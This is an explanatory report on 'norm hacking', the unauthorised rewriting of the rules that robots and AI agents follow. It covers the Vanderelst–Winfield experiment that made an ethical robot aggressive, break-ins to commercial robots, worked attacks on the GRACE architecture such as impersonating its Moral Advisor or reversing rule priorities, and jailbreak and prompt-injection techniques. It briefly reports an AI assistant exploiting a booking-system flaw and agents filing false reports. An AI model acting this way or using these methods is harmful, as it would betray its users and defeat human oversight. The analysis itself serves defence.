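# Norm hacking and specification tampering: how outsiders can alter the rules an AI system follows, and how to prevent it

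## What does it mean to tamper with an AI system's norms?

Specification tampering, or norm hacking, is an unauthorised change to the stored rules that an AI system follows, made by someone other than the system itself. Many AI systems have such rules: a hospital robot may have one about medicines, and a shop's website chatbot usually has a page of instructions from the shop. Because these rules are stored as data, someone can redirect the system by rewriting them, even while its sensors, planning and motors still work as designed.

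A care robot that carries medicines to nursing home residents might have a rule from its manufacturer to "never withhold a prescribed dose that is due". If an outsider changes "never" to "always", the robot will withhold every one of those doses, even though nothing in it has broken. It will still recognise the residents, read the schedule correctly and find the right room.

### Norms and their stored form

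A norm is a statement of what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. Definitions of human norms usually add a social condition. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. A machine's norms don't need this condition, because a line in a rule file governs a robot whether or not any person has ever followed it. This is part of what makes a robot's norms vulnerable to tampering, since nobody can rewrite overnight a norm about medicines that many people hold, but the robot's copy may be a single entry in a file.

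Malle and colleagues also discuss a formal notation for norms, 𝔻(A, C), where A is the action, C is the context and 𝔻 takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). Omissions count as actions, so in the medicine rule A is withholding the dose, C is the situation in which a prescribed dose is due, and the value is 0. An attacker could raise the value to 1, or could narrow C until the rule covers hardly any doses. Someone skimming the file would be much less likely to notice the second change.

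The normative specification is the stored form of all the norms that a system's designers mean it to follow, whether as logical rules, text or learned parameters. It includes the default for cases that no individual norm covers and the order of priority among rules that conflict. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue agent that checks what people have said about their private information before it shares any. When nobody has said anything about a matter, such an agent needs a default, which can either forbid everything that nobody has permitted or permit everything that nobody has forbidden. Olson and colleagues find the first more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as sharing user information, and the second for simple ones, such as walking. Switching the default would change the answer to every question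 that the individual norms leave open, without changing the norms themselves. An unauthorised change to the default is therefore tampering, and so is an unauthorised change to the order of priority.

What a forged norm can do depends on how the system uses norms. In SocialBot, norms only constrain action. The agent first chooses a plan and then checks whether it is permissible, so a forged obligation would let an act through but would not initiate it. In the design that Malle and colleagues sketch, prescriptions generate goals, so a forged prescription could cause the robot to act. The term "norm-following system" covers both designs because it means any AI system in which a normative specification constrains the choice of action.

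The phrase "norm hacking" has no settled use in the research literature. Olson and Forbus, in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, use the term "adversarial norm training" when the target is a system that learns its norms, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) classifies a related case as "agent corruption". "Norm hacking" can also naturally be read as exploiting rules rather than changing them. The essay *The Coming AI Hackers* defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation that "subverts the rules or norms" of a system. A hacker in that sense can profit from a gap in the rules while leaving them intact, as a clever accountant does with the tax code. "Specification tampering" is a clumsier term, but it makes clearer that the rules themselves are changed.

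### Where the norms are kept, and who can change them

An AI system's norms are easiest to read when they are written by hand as explicit logical rules. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) lists formal logic as the first basis for rule-based "ethical governors", components that hold an autonomous agent to its rules. The care robot's medicine rule is an everyday example. Normally the manufacturer can change the rule, and so can anyone to whom the manufacturer gives access, which may be many people. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), the roboticist Alan Winfield imagined ethical rules in a script that a support engineer or even the user could edit.

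A more recent paper, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), proposes wrapping an AI agent in a structure with a separate Moral Module, which holds explicit rules and works out what kinds of action they permit. A "Moral Advisor" outside the machine has final authority to revise those rules. The Advisor could be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts or some mixture of these.

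Other systems learn norms from what people tell them. Olson and colleagues give the example of Karli, who tells her assistant, "Do not share my medical records." Later she marries and says that it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. The assistant stores each statement as a time-stamped record of context, behaviour and evaluation, in a part of its knowledge base that holds only Karli's norms. The later, narrower permission makes an exception to the earlier ban. Karli can change the specification just by talking, which makes the method attractive but also leaves it open to tampering.

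It is fairly clear who has a say over Karli's own records, but much less clear who has a say over the customs of a household or a town, since a robot learning those customs has to take instruction from more or less everybody around it. Malle and colleagues concede that some teachers "will actively try to corrupt the agent", but trust the rest of the community to make up for them. Olson, writing alone, was less trusting, and argued that a system that learns its norms purely from such evidence has to get lucky with its inputs to produce ethical outputs.

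For systems built on language models, the norms are often plain text. A system prompt is text that the operator places before a conversation to direct the model's behaviour. A shop's prompt, for example, might tell its chatbot not to promise refunds without a receipt. An AI agent can get similar instructions from a file, which it loads at the start of a job and follows throughout. A programming agent's file might forbid it to access the payroll database. The operator's staff control the system prompt, but anyone with write access to the folder can change the instruction file, and in a shared project that can mean dozens of people.

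A sentence in a system prompt can work as a norm. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic changed the system prompt during a model's training to explicitly allow reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task by cheating. As the developer, Anthropic was entitled to make that edit. In May 2025, by contrast, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for strange political replies from its chatbot Grok.

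Finally, norms can be stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A chat assistant will probably decline to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, even if its system prompt doesn't mention neighbours or threats. The developer can change this disposition through further training, called fine-tuning. Customers can too if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and so can anyone with a copy of a model whose weights are public. Nobody can read the norm directly from the weights. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem. A single opaque function contains both the pursuit of goals and the constraints on it, so an auditor can't see the grounds for a decision.

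Real systems keep norms in more than one of these places. Malle and colleagues recommend this for robots, with legal and moral norms built in at the start and learned norms added to them. At least two groups of people then shape the specification, and they may not know of each other's changes.

### Integrity

The outsider in the nursing home violates what computer security calls integrity. Data have integrity when nobody has changed them without authorization. Security engineers group integrity with confidentiality, which means that only authorized people can read the data, and availability, which means that authorized people can use the data when they need to.

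In the care robot example, attacks on confidentiality, availability and integrity have different effects. A thief who copies the medicine rules breaches confidentiality, but the residents still get their pills as before, and posting the rules in the nurses' office would probably harm no one. Someone who cuts the robot off from the server that holds its rules attacks availability. The robot then stops, or continues without the rules if it was designed to, and the staff have some chance of noticing the lost connection. Someone who edits the rules breaches integrity. The robot loads the edited file without an error and starts its rounds on time, so the staff have less reason to suspect a problem.

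Integrity is a narrow idea that depends on who is entitled to change what. For example, Jahn and colleagues describe an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the rule stops the assistant from alerting anyone, and it does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects, so the system adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.

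A correction should work this way. But if an impostor could send feedback through the same channel, the system would treat it the same way, and the impostor's rule would outrank the rules it was meant to displace. Both operations change the stored data identically, so whether a change is a correction or tampering depends on whether the sender really held the office of Moral Advisor, which is a fact outside the machine.

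### Outsider, insider, owner, user and system

We can classify most cases by whether the stored norms changed and whether the person who changed them had the right to. The outsider at the nursing home changed them without that right.

Now suppose a technician who has a password for updating the robot's maps uses it to edit the medicine rule. This is also tampering by the definition, because he wasn't authorised to make that change. The resident goes without her pills whoever did it, but the robot needs different protection against the technician because he already has access, while an outsider must first gain it. Winfield distinguished between these risks in his Robohub article. He thought the best protection against users and engineers who choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, was to have no adjustable ethics settings at all. He considered malicious hackers the most serious risk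 and did not think hard-coding would stop them.

The manager of the nursing home, by contrast, has the right to set the robot's rules, and she orders it to withhold medicine from residents who are behind with their fees. The order may well be illegal, but the robot's access controls allow it. The integrity of the robot's bad norms is intact, since a check of its rules against the approved copy would find no discrepancy, because she approved them. Winfield, with Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal in mind, worried about manufacturers misusing the same authority, and saw no technical step that would help. Norms can also be bad without bad intentions. Steinert and Coggins list seven problems with robots that comply with norms, including biased norms, outdated norms and paternalism, and none of them requires an attacker.

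People can also get around norms without changing them. A resident's nephew tells the robot that he is a doctor and that he has cancelled the evening dose. If the robot believes him, it withholds the medicine because it thinks no dose is due, though its rule is unchanged. Similarly, people can try to persuade a language model to act against its training. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested this with persona attacks, prompts that have the model play a character, on models with moral behaviour trained into their weights. In scenarios where the model acts as an agent, the attacks lowered the ethical score of a base model without this training by 0.162 on average and that of a morally trained one by 0.031, with the strongest evidence at 27 billion parameters. The training made models more resistant to persuasion, but this result has little bearing on tampering, because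 a persona attack leaves the weights unchanged, while an attacker who can fine-tune the model can alter the moral training itself. Prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in a document or web page for an instruction, need not alter the stored norms either.

Persuasion and tampering are not always easy to separate, though. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which someone who did not own an AI agent persuaded it to write a "constitution" with him for the chat channel it managed. The agent's memory file linked to the document, which was stored online where he could edit it. He later added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in particular ways. The first step was persuasion, but the later edits were straightforward specification tampering by someone with no authority over the agent, which had no way to notice that a hostile person had changed its rules.

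Finally, a system may find loopholes by itself. Suppose the medicine rule has an exception for residents who are asleep, and the robot has learned to save time by arriving after bedtime. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance, which means that the agent follows the letter of a norm but circumvents its purpose. Sometimes an agent breaks the letter of a rule too. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. In this account, the assistant hacked the booking system, but no outsider rewrote the assistant's own rules.

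### Why this is not ordinary hacking

An attacker who hijacks a robot to harm a resident has to keep control of it while he finds the right room, steers round the furniture and times the act, perhaps over a connection that keeps dropping. An attacker who changes the robot's norm needs none of these skills, because the robot already has them. The better the robot is at its work, the more reliably it carries out the altered rule. Winfield's explanation was that ethical and unethical behaviour draw on the same abilities. He and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst had turned a helpful robot into a hostile one by changing how it calculated a single value.

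Safeguards inside the machine may not prevent the harm from tampering, and may even enforce a corrupted rule. In the design by Jahn and colleagues, the Moral Module passes its list of permitted kinds of action to two other components. One chooses an action that fits the list, and the other, the Guard, blocks any action that does not. Neither checks whether the list is correct. If a rule behind the list were corrupted, the Guard would allow the harmful action and block the right one, and an engineer who tested the Guard would find no fault in it.

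The distinction between changing a robot's norms and changing its software matters more when the norms sit in a prompt, a shared document or the things that people say to the machine, because far more people can reach those than can reach the code. The man with the holidays, for example, needed only edit rights to one document. The distinction may have little practical interest for a robot that keeps everything on one disk, since anybody able to write to its rule file could probably write to its software too.

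## How small a change can turn an ethical robot against the person it serves?

Changing one line of code can turn an ethical robot against the person it serves, at least in a laboratory. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) started with a robot that helped a player win a game, edited one line of its program, and made it cause the player to lose. Because they were working on their own code, the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same. Better evidence comes from security researchers, who have been breaking into commercial robots since at least 2017 and have often found that no password was required.

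### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles them and takes bets on where the ball is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a player whose robot assistant can see through the cups and stops her when she is about to pick the wrong one.

The experimenters built a version of this with two Naos, humanoid robots 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two marked spots on the floor, called response buttons, replaced the cups, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. A red Nao stood in for the human player and a blue one was the assistant. At the start of each trial, the assistant received the correct answer. The player set off towards a button the experimenters had picked for it, which was sometimes the wrong one.

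The assistant ran an Ethical Layer, a module that sits on top of the robot's ordinary controller and can force or prevent an action. In this experiment, about once a second, the layer generated a list of possible actions, predicted their outcomes and scored them against ethical rules.

The generation module lists five candidate actions. The assistant can do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, or stay where it is and point at either one.

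The prediction module predicts where both robots would end up after each action. It first infers the player's goal by checking which button lies at the smaller angle to the player's path. Then it extends both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths come within 0.5 metres of each other, it predicts that both robots will stop there, because both have obstacle avoidance. If the assistant points at a button, the module assumes that the player will believe the assistant and go there.

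The evaluation module turns each predicted outcome into a score between 0 and 1, using a single measurement, the final distance d in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − t))), with b = 10 and t = 0.25

The constant t is the distance at which the score reaches one half, and b sets how sharply the score rises around that point. With these values, the score is close to a yes-or-no measure. It is about 0.08 on the wrong button, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at half a metre. The assistant's only ethical rule is to prefer outcomes in which the player ends up away from the wrong button.

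### One line of code

The evaluation module calculates q twice for each action, once from where the player would end up and once from where the assistant would. One line of code then determines which score the assistant acts on. The ethical robot uses the player's score, the competitive robot uses its own score, and the aggressive robot uses the negative of the player's score. The module picks the action with the highest result and imposes it if the best and worst results differ by more than 0.2.

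Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart (an invented figure) and the player is walking towards the wrong one. If the assistant does nothing, the player will end up on the wrong button, so d = 0 and q = 1/(1 + exp(2.5)), or about 0.08. If the assistant points to the correct button, the player should turn round and finish 2 metres from the wrong one, so q = 1/(1 + exp(−17.5)), or about 1.00. The ethical robot therefore points to the correct button, because doing so gives the higher q.

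With the minus sign, the same two actions score −0.08 and −1.00. Doing nothing now scores higher, so the aggressive robot stands still and lets the player lose. Pointing to the wrong button would score the same, but it is unnecessary because the player is already heading there. If the player heads for the correct button instead, doing nothing scores −1.00 and pointing to the wrong one scores −0.08, so the robot points to the wrong one.

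The 0.2 threshold does not protect against this change. It is meant to stop the robot from intervening when its choice would make little difference, but the minus sign leaves the gap between the best and worst scores unchanged at about 0.92.

The competitive robot acts on a much smaller difference. If it stands midway between the buttons, 1 metre from each, doing nothing scores 0.999 and walking to the correct button scores 1.000. The scores are so close because the formula measures distance from the wrong button and gives no special credit for reaching the correct one. The robot still walks to the correct button because the module picks the action with the highest score, however small the margin.

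In the trials, the robots behaved like this:

| Assistant | Score it acts on | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's | Does nothing, and the player wins | Points to the correct button, and the player changes course and wins |
| Competitive | Its own | Walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Walks to the correct button, while the player carries on to the wrong one |
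| Aggressive | The player's, negated | Points to the wrong button, and the player changes course and loses | Does nothing, and the player loses |

The ethical and aggressive robots look the same when they stand still, but the ethical one does so when the player has chosen correctly and the aggressive one when the player has chosen wrongly. A player who doesn't know the answer can't tell which robot it is until the reward or penalty arrives.

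### Limits of the experiment

Vanderelst and Winfield show traces for six cases, one for each combination of assistant type and the player's first choice, with three replications of each. These traces are enough to show that the edit works, but they give no success rate, and three replications would be too few to estimate one.

The player was also a robot, programmed to follow any pointing arm, so it was much easier to misdirect than a person, who might hesitate or stop trusting the assistant after losing once. An overhead camera system gave the assistant the location of everything, and the experimenters gave it the right answer. A care robot would have to work out both for itself. If it were often wrong about what its patient needs, it would be worse at both helping and deliberately harming them.

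The change took only "a single line" partly because Vanderelst and Winfield wrote the program so tidily. All of the robot's ethics passed through one number, so one minus sign could reverse all of it. A robot with a hundred separate rules about medicines, privacy and doors has no such number, and an attacker would have to decide which rules to change and how. Vanderelst and Winfield would probably reply that this only makes the edit longer. They call their own result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming take the same abilities. I think this is right for any machine that predicts outcomes and picks the one with the highest score, even without the experiment as evidence.

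Vanderelst and Winfield drew different conclusions from the same experiment in 2016 and 2018. In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they still advocated ethical robots and worried mostly about unscrupulous designers. In a Robohub article of the same name that year, Winfield wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that the answer was to make a robot's ethics impossible to hack. By the 2018 version, they had serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical robots at all. They argued that explicit ethics made robots uniquely vulnerable to hacking and that engineering alone could not solve the problem. However, they gave only brief evidence that such hacking was likely, noting that researchers had already hacked cars.

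### Break-ins to Nao and Pepper

By then, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) had already examined the Nao's security in *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, a study for the security company IOActive. They looked at technology from six vendors, including Pepper, a humanoid from the Nao's manufacturer that works mainly in shops and other businesses, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Some important services accepted commands from anyone, without a username or password. Most of the robots also didn't properly check whether a person had the right to install applications or update the operating system. If a robot did not verify its firmware (its core software), an attacker could replace the firmware and change how the robot behaved.

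The total of 50 is not very informative, since Cerrudo and Apa did not attempt a thorough audit and had only the software for some of the robots, but they found many of the problems in every robot they tested. Engadget (2017) reported that IOActive had also overridden the safety features of industrial robots that, according to the company, could fracture a skull even at low speed. Those safety features were probably the closest thing the machines had to norms.

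In 2018 IOActive demonstrated ransomware, software that disables a machine until its owner pays, on the robots Nao and Pepper. Both store their tasks in behaviour files, which contain the code for actions such as greeting a customer, recognising her face and offering her a discount. The researchers showed that an intruder could alter these files over the network, so that a robot in a shop might swear at customers. The intruder could also disable the factory reset, making the change hard for the owner to undo. IOActive had notified the manufacturer, SoftBank, in January 2017 and knew of no fix when it published.

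This comes close to specification tampering, on the same model of robot that Vanderelst and Winfield used. But the files described what the robot should do, with no separate rules about what it must not do. An intruder in the shell game might not have found the decisive line on the Nao, because a desktop computer controlled both robots over Wi-Fi and the Ethical Layer probably ran there.

University researchers were slow to study robot security. When *Adding Salt to Pepper* was published in 2018, its authors knew of no earlier scientific paper with a structured security assessment of any humanoid robot.

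### Break-ins since 2025

Most of the recent findings concern Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and relatively affordable humanoids. This may reflect which robots researchers can afford more than Unitree's standards. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) broke into its G1 humanoid, but in *Cybersecurity AI* they called the robot's security the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

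They gained root access, which gives unrestricted control of a computer, including the ability to replace almost any file on it. An attacker only had to be within Bluetooth range, because every unit used the same built-in key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability listings of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, names four Unitree products that share the affected firmware, two humanoids and two quadrupeds.

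The G1 encrypted its configuration files in two layers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues broke the outer layer, which used one key for the whole fleet, but only partly worked out the inner one, so they did not show that they could rewrite a setting. They point out that the outer layer was meant to keep the settings confidential but provides no authentication, so it would not have shown whether somebody had changed them. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company whose own AI tool the paper recommends as a defence, so the paper's broader warnings deserve some caution. The claim of root access is easier to accept because INCIBE lists the same flaw.

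The recent case most like norm hacking involves Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Its owners can build simple programs from blocks in a phone app and assign a program to a button on the controller. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes two ways that he and a colleague found to substitute their own program. One worked over the local network. The attacker did not have to log in, and the substituted program survived a restart, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The other changed the programs stored in the owner's phone app. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27510 Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* attributes this flaw to missing integrity protection.

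In both cases the owner presses a familiar button and the robot runs the attacker's program with root privileges. As with the care robot's medicine rule, the attacker doesn't need to be there when it happens. Laflamme reports that Unitree released a fix for the phone-app flaw in February 2026, but the company will probably leave the network flaw open in the educational version of the robot because of that version's purpose.

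Later in 2026 Laflamme also gained root access to the educational version of the G1, this time to the computer that runs its motors, camera and speaker. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian security magazine report, says he reproduced the flaws on four robots. Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey from earlier in the year, had described such spread only as a possibility. His test involved just two robots in one room, so it did not show that an attack could spread widely. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree has since released firmware that should block the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this himself.

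Other break-ins gave attackers control of a robot without changing anything stored in it. The Vision 60 is a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, a researcher from the security firm Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid, which stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The Darknavy team did this by sending commands directly to the motors. An Ethical Layer might not have helped, even with its rules intact, because such commands could bypass it.

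These cases don't seem to be unusual. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a new database of publicly disclosed flaws. Of its 255 robot-specific entries, 167 (65.5%) could be exploited over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only about half of the 255 had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. The database includes only published flaws, so it doesn't show what share of robots are vulnerable, and some flaws with no confirmed fix may have been fixed.

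None of these researchers broke into a robot with an Ethical Layer or rewrote a robot's ethical rules. I infer that an outsider could do so because an intruder with root access can normally replace any file on the computer, including one that contains the rules. I think this inference is fairly safe for robots like the G1, but the intruder would still have to find the right line to change. Vanderelst and Winfield knew where theirs was because they had written it. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 before he could fully compromise it, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), and an intruder who also wanted to alter its norms would then have to understand how the software used them. If a whole fleet ran the same software, though, someone would only have to do that work once.

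## Where can a norm-following system be attacked?

An attacker can redirect a norm-following system by interfering with its rules, the facts it applies them to, the definitions of the words in them, the person entitled to correct them, or the component that enforces them. Only some of these attacks change the stored norms and so count as specification tampering, but all of them can lead to the same harmful act. Investigators therefore have to work back from the act to find which part was attacked.

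GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment), an architecture that Jahn and colleagues proposed in January 2026, is a good worked example because it keeps these parts separate. It is still mostly a design, with two proof-of-concept programs, one for agents that learn from rewards and one for language models. When Jahn and colleagues wrote, they were still developing the full system and had not yet measured how reliably it keeps an agent to its norms.

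### How GRACE reaches a decision

GRACE has three modules. The Moral Module lists the permissible types of action, which are broad descriptions, such as "protect this patient's data", that many concrete actions could satisfy. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks a concrete action. The Guard blocks that action if it doesn't fit the list, and the Decision-Making Module may then have to choose again.

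The Moral Module's rules form what Jahn and colleagues call a reason theory, which has three parts. Reasons are kinds of fact that count for or against an action, such as the fact that a piece of data is private. Default rules link such a fact to a type of action, such as "if X is private, protect X." A priority order determines which of two rules the agent follows when it can't follow both.

This logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of GRACE, applies it to a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If a person is on the bridge, the robot must wait, because it would otherwise push them into the water. If a person is drowning, the robot must rescue them. When someone on the bridge blocks the way to someone in the water, the facts trigger both rules, but the robot can't obey both. The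 rescue rule has higher priority, so it defeats the waiting rule, and the robot is only obliged to rescue. The waiting rule stays in the theory and applies again as soon as the conflict is gone.

The therapy assistant in the GRACE paper has three rules once the Moral Advisor has corrected it:

- Privacy: if data are private, protect them.
- Wishes: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.
- Reporting: if harm is foreseeable, report it.

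The wish rule and the reporting rule both outrank the privacy rule, but neither outranks the other.

Suppose the corrected assistant gets the same message as before, in which a patient says he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The Moral Module infers that his location is private and that harm is foreseeable, so the privacy rule and the reporting rule both apply. They conflict because an effective report would have to disclose where he is. The reporting rule has higher priority, so it defeats the privacy rule and leaves reporting as the only permissible type of action. The Decision-Making Module proposes calling the emergency services, and the Guard confirms that the call counts as a report and allows it.

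### Six ways to interfere

Jahn and colleagues mention that researchers could test "oversight hacking" on their design, but they don't work through any attacks. The six attacks below are this report's own analysis, derived from the published rules rather than from an experiment.

The smallest change an intruder can make is to the priority order. Ranking privacy above reporting leaves the wording of all three rules intact. The patient's message triggers the same two rules as before, but privacy now overrides reporting, and the only permissible type of action is to protect his location. The Decision-Making Module will probably do nothing, since that doesn't disclose his location. If its language model detects that the man is in danger and proposes the emergency call anyway, the Guard will block the call because it discloses his location.

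An intact Guard can enforce a harmful norm in this way. The Guard is designed for an agent that behaves worse than its norms, but after the reversal the agent may behave better than its norms. A more reliable Guard would then block the ambulance more consistently.

Deleting the reporting rule has the same effect on this patient, because his message then triggers only the privacy rule. The difference appears when the Moral Advisor notices that the assistant did nothing and objects. The Moral Module then checks whether it already has a rule to report foreseeable harm. After a deletion it finds none, so it adds one and ranks it above every rule that applied in that case, which repairs the damage but comes too late to help the man in the park.

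If an attacker reverses a priority, the rule is still there but ranked wrongly. The procedure that Jahn and colleagues describe adds priorities but doesn't remove any. The correction would therefore place reporting above privacy while the forged entry still placed privacy above reporting. A strict order can't contain both, so a programmer would have to decide in advance which entry to keep. In either case, the module can attribute a mistake only to its own rules or to a failure of the other two modules. It can't attribute one to a break-in, so it would treat the repair as ordinary learning.

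An intruder can also falsify the facts without changing the rules. Suppose he cuts the second half of the patient's sentence before it reaches the Moral Module. The module then receives only the part about going to the park, so it finds a private location and no foreseeable harm. Conversely, someone with access to the patient's account could invent a threat of self-harm, and the assistant would send an ambulance to a person who is fine. All three modules receive the patient's message, so if an intruder alters only the Moral Module's copy, the other two still receive the original. The published design doesn't compare the copies, but an engineer could add a step that does.

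Definitions are a less obvious target. Some part of the system has to decide that "I will hurt myself" counts as foreseeable harm. If an intruder changes this test so that harm means only harm to other people, the reporting rule will read the same but never apply to this patient. The intruder could also change what counts as a report. Jahn and colleagues note that the Guard might reject a call to a number that isn't an emergency number, so it needs some record of emergency numbers. If the intruder added a false entry to that record, the assistant could report the danger to a phone that nobody answers, and the Guard would approve. Both changes are tampering, since a norm includes the circumstances in which it applies and the action it requires.

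An intruder who can pass for the Moral Advisor can change the rules without having access to where they are stored. When the Advisor gives feedback, it names the action it objects to, the type of action it expected and the reason. After the assistant has correctly called for help, an impostor could object that the assistant should have kept the matter within the session because the man is in treatment. The Moral Module would add this as a new rule and rank it above privacy and reporting. From then on, the assistant would stay silent whenever a patient in treatment was in danger.

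The impostor has to time his objection carefully, because a new rule outranks only the rules that applied in the case he comments on. If he objected during a session about insomnia, his rule would have no ranking against the reporting rule, and the Decision-Making Module could still choose to call for help. Jahn and colleagues would allow the agent to challenge its rules, at least in principle, but the Advisor has the final say, and an impostor would have it too.

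Disabling the Guard alone probably does the least harm of the six. The Moral Module still produces the right list, the Decision-Making Module still receives it, and the emergency call goes through unless the language model ignores the list, which would put the patient in danger. This might happen, since hard guarantees for such a component are difficult or impossible. An intruder who has already reversed the priority has a reason to leave the Guard running, because without it a model that ignored the forged list could still call the ambulance.

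### Prompt injection

Systems built on language models are especially easy to deceive about facts. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's messages and any documents it opens as a single sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate instructions from text it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a source that the model later opens by itself, such as an email or a web page. The user may never see the planted text, which makes the attack harder to detect.

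The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, uses the term more broadly to include jailbreaking, where the user himself writes a prompt to get past the model's training. He describes four techniques, which attackers often combine. They may disguise a forbidden request, for instance in a cipher or a language rare in the training data. They may show the model many examples of bad answers so that it continues the pattern, or give it a character to play. They may also make the model's norms conflict, which he considers the most effective technique and the hardest to prevent.

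In GRACE, the damage from an injected instruction depends on which module reads it. Suppose the assistant opens a web page that tells it to send the patient's notes to a stranger. The model inside the Decision-Making Module may try to comply, but the Guard should block the message because it breaks the privacy rule. This is a strength of keeping the rules outside the model. But the Moral Module also has to turn text into facts, and a developer might well use a language model for that. If planted text led this second model to treat the conversation as a rehearsal for a play, the module would find no foreseeable harm, and the Guard would enforce a list based on that mistake.

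Prompt injection leads to tampering only when the model can change its stored norms, for example when an agent can edit its own instruction file.

### Playing one norm against another

Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict. Millière gives the example of a user who says that he is preparing for a school debate and has nobody to practise with. Helping him would normally be right, but if he wants the model to defend discrimination, helping means producing a hateful speech. The user makes refusing seem so unhelpful that the model helps, as it was trained to, even though he has neither altered nor denied the norm against harm. A prompt can also make a norm seem irrelevant, for example by placing the request in a story where the usual rules don't hold.

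Millière blames the way developers train models to follow these norms. They reward good answers to particular kinds of prompt, which gives the model a set of separate habits but no method for weighing one against another. In an unfamiliar case, the model follows whichever habit the wording activates most strongly. People fall for similar tricks, as when an employee breaks a security rule for someone posing as a colleague with a deadline. But Millière thinks people are much harder to fool because they can stop and ask what would happen if they refused.

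He rejects the possible objection that the models simply fail to notice how absurd some of these stories are. He says the debate story isn't absurd, and that even if it were true, the model would still have to choose between helping a student and avoiding hate speech. He adds that models can usually recognise a far-fetched story when asked about it directly.

Millière's own tests used DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of them, the model mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning but complied anyway. In another, it refused, but its reasoning had already spelled out the dangerous information. These are individual demonstrations and don't establish a success rate. He also cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's o1 failed to resist 28% of attacks that used the most effective techniques. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak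 evidence of how often such attacks succeed now. If his explanation is right, successful attacks should become rarer as developers train models to reason about the norms themselves. He found OpenAI's early results with this approach promising.

GRACE has a partial defence because its priorities are explicit, so a sad story can't change how a rule is ranked. But some rules aren't ranked against each other. Jahn and colleagues consider the patient adding, "please do not intervene on my plan". The wish rule then applies as well as the reporting rule, and the two conflict. Because neither has priority, calling for help and leaving him alone are both permissible. The Decision-Making Module chooses between them, and may consider which option better serves its own task.

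In the paper's example, the system calls for help. But one sentence has made the call optional rather than obligatory, and anybody holding the patient's phone could type that sentence. The earlier design by Baum and colleagues chose at random between sets of obligations that it couldn't rank. If the odds were even, the same sentence would have cancelled half of the calls.

### False reports

Attackers can also target enforcement. GRACE relies on a Moral Advisor, but on a platform where agents from many owners compete, the operator may have to rely on the agents to report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested what happens when some agents report dishonestly.

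In three simulated environments, language model agents advertised products on social media, competed to give the answer users preferred, or fished in a shared lake. The agents received norms in plain language, adapted from real documents such as Meta's advertising policies. Any agent could report another for breaking a norm, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing more.

Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, fishing or reports. They made others by prompting a model to win at all costs, and in some versions they also hinted that it should misuse reports or explicitly told it to.

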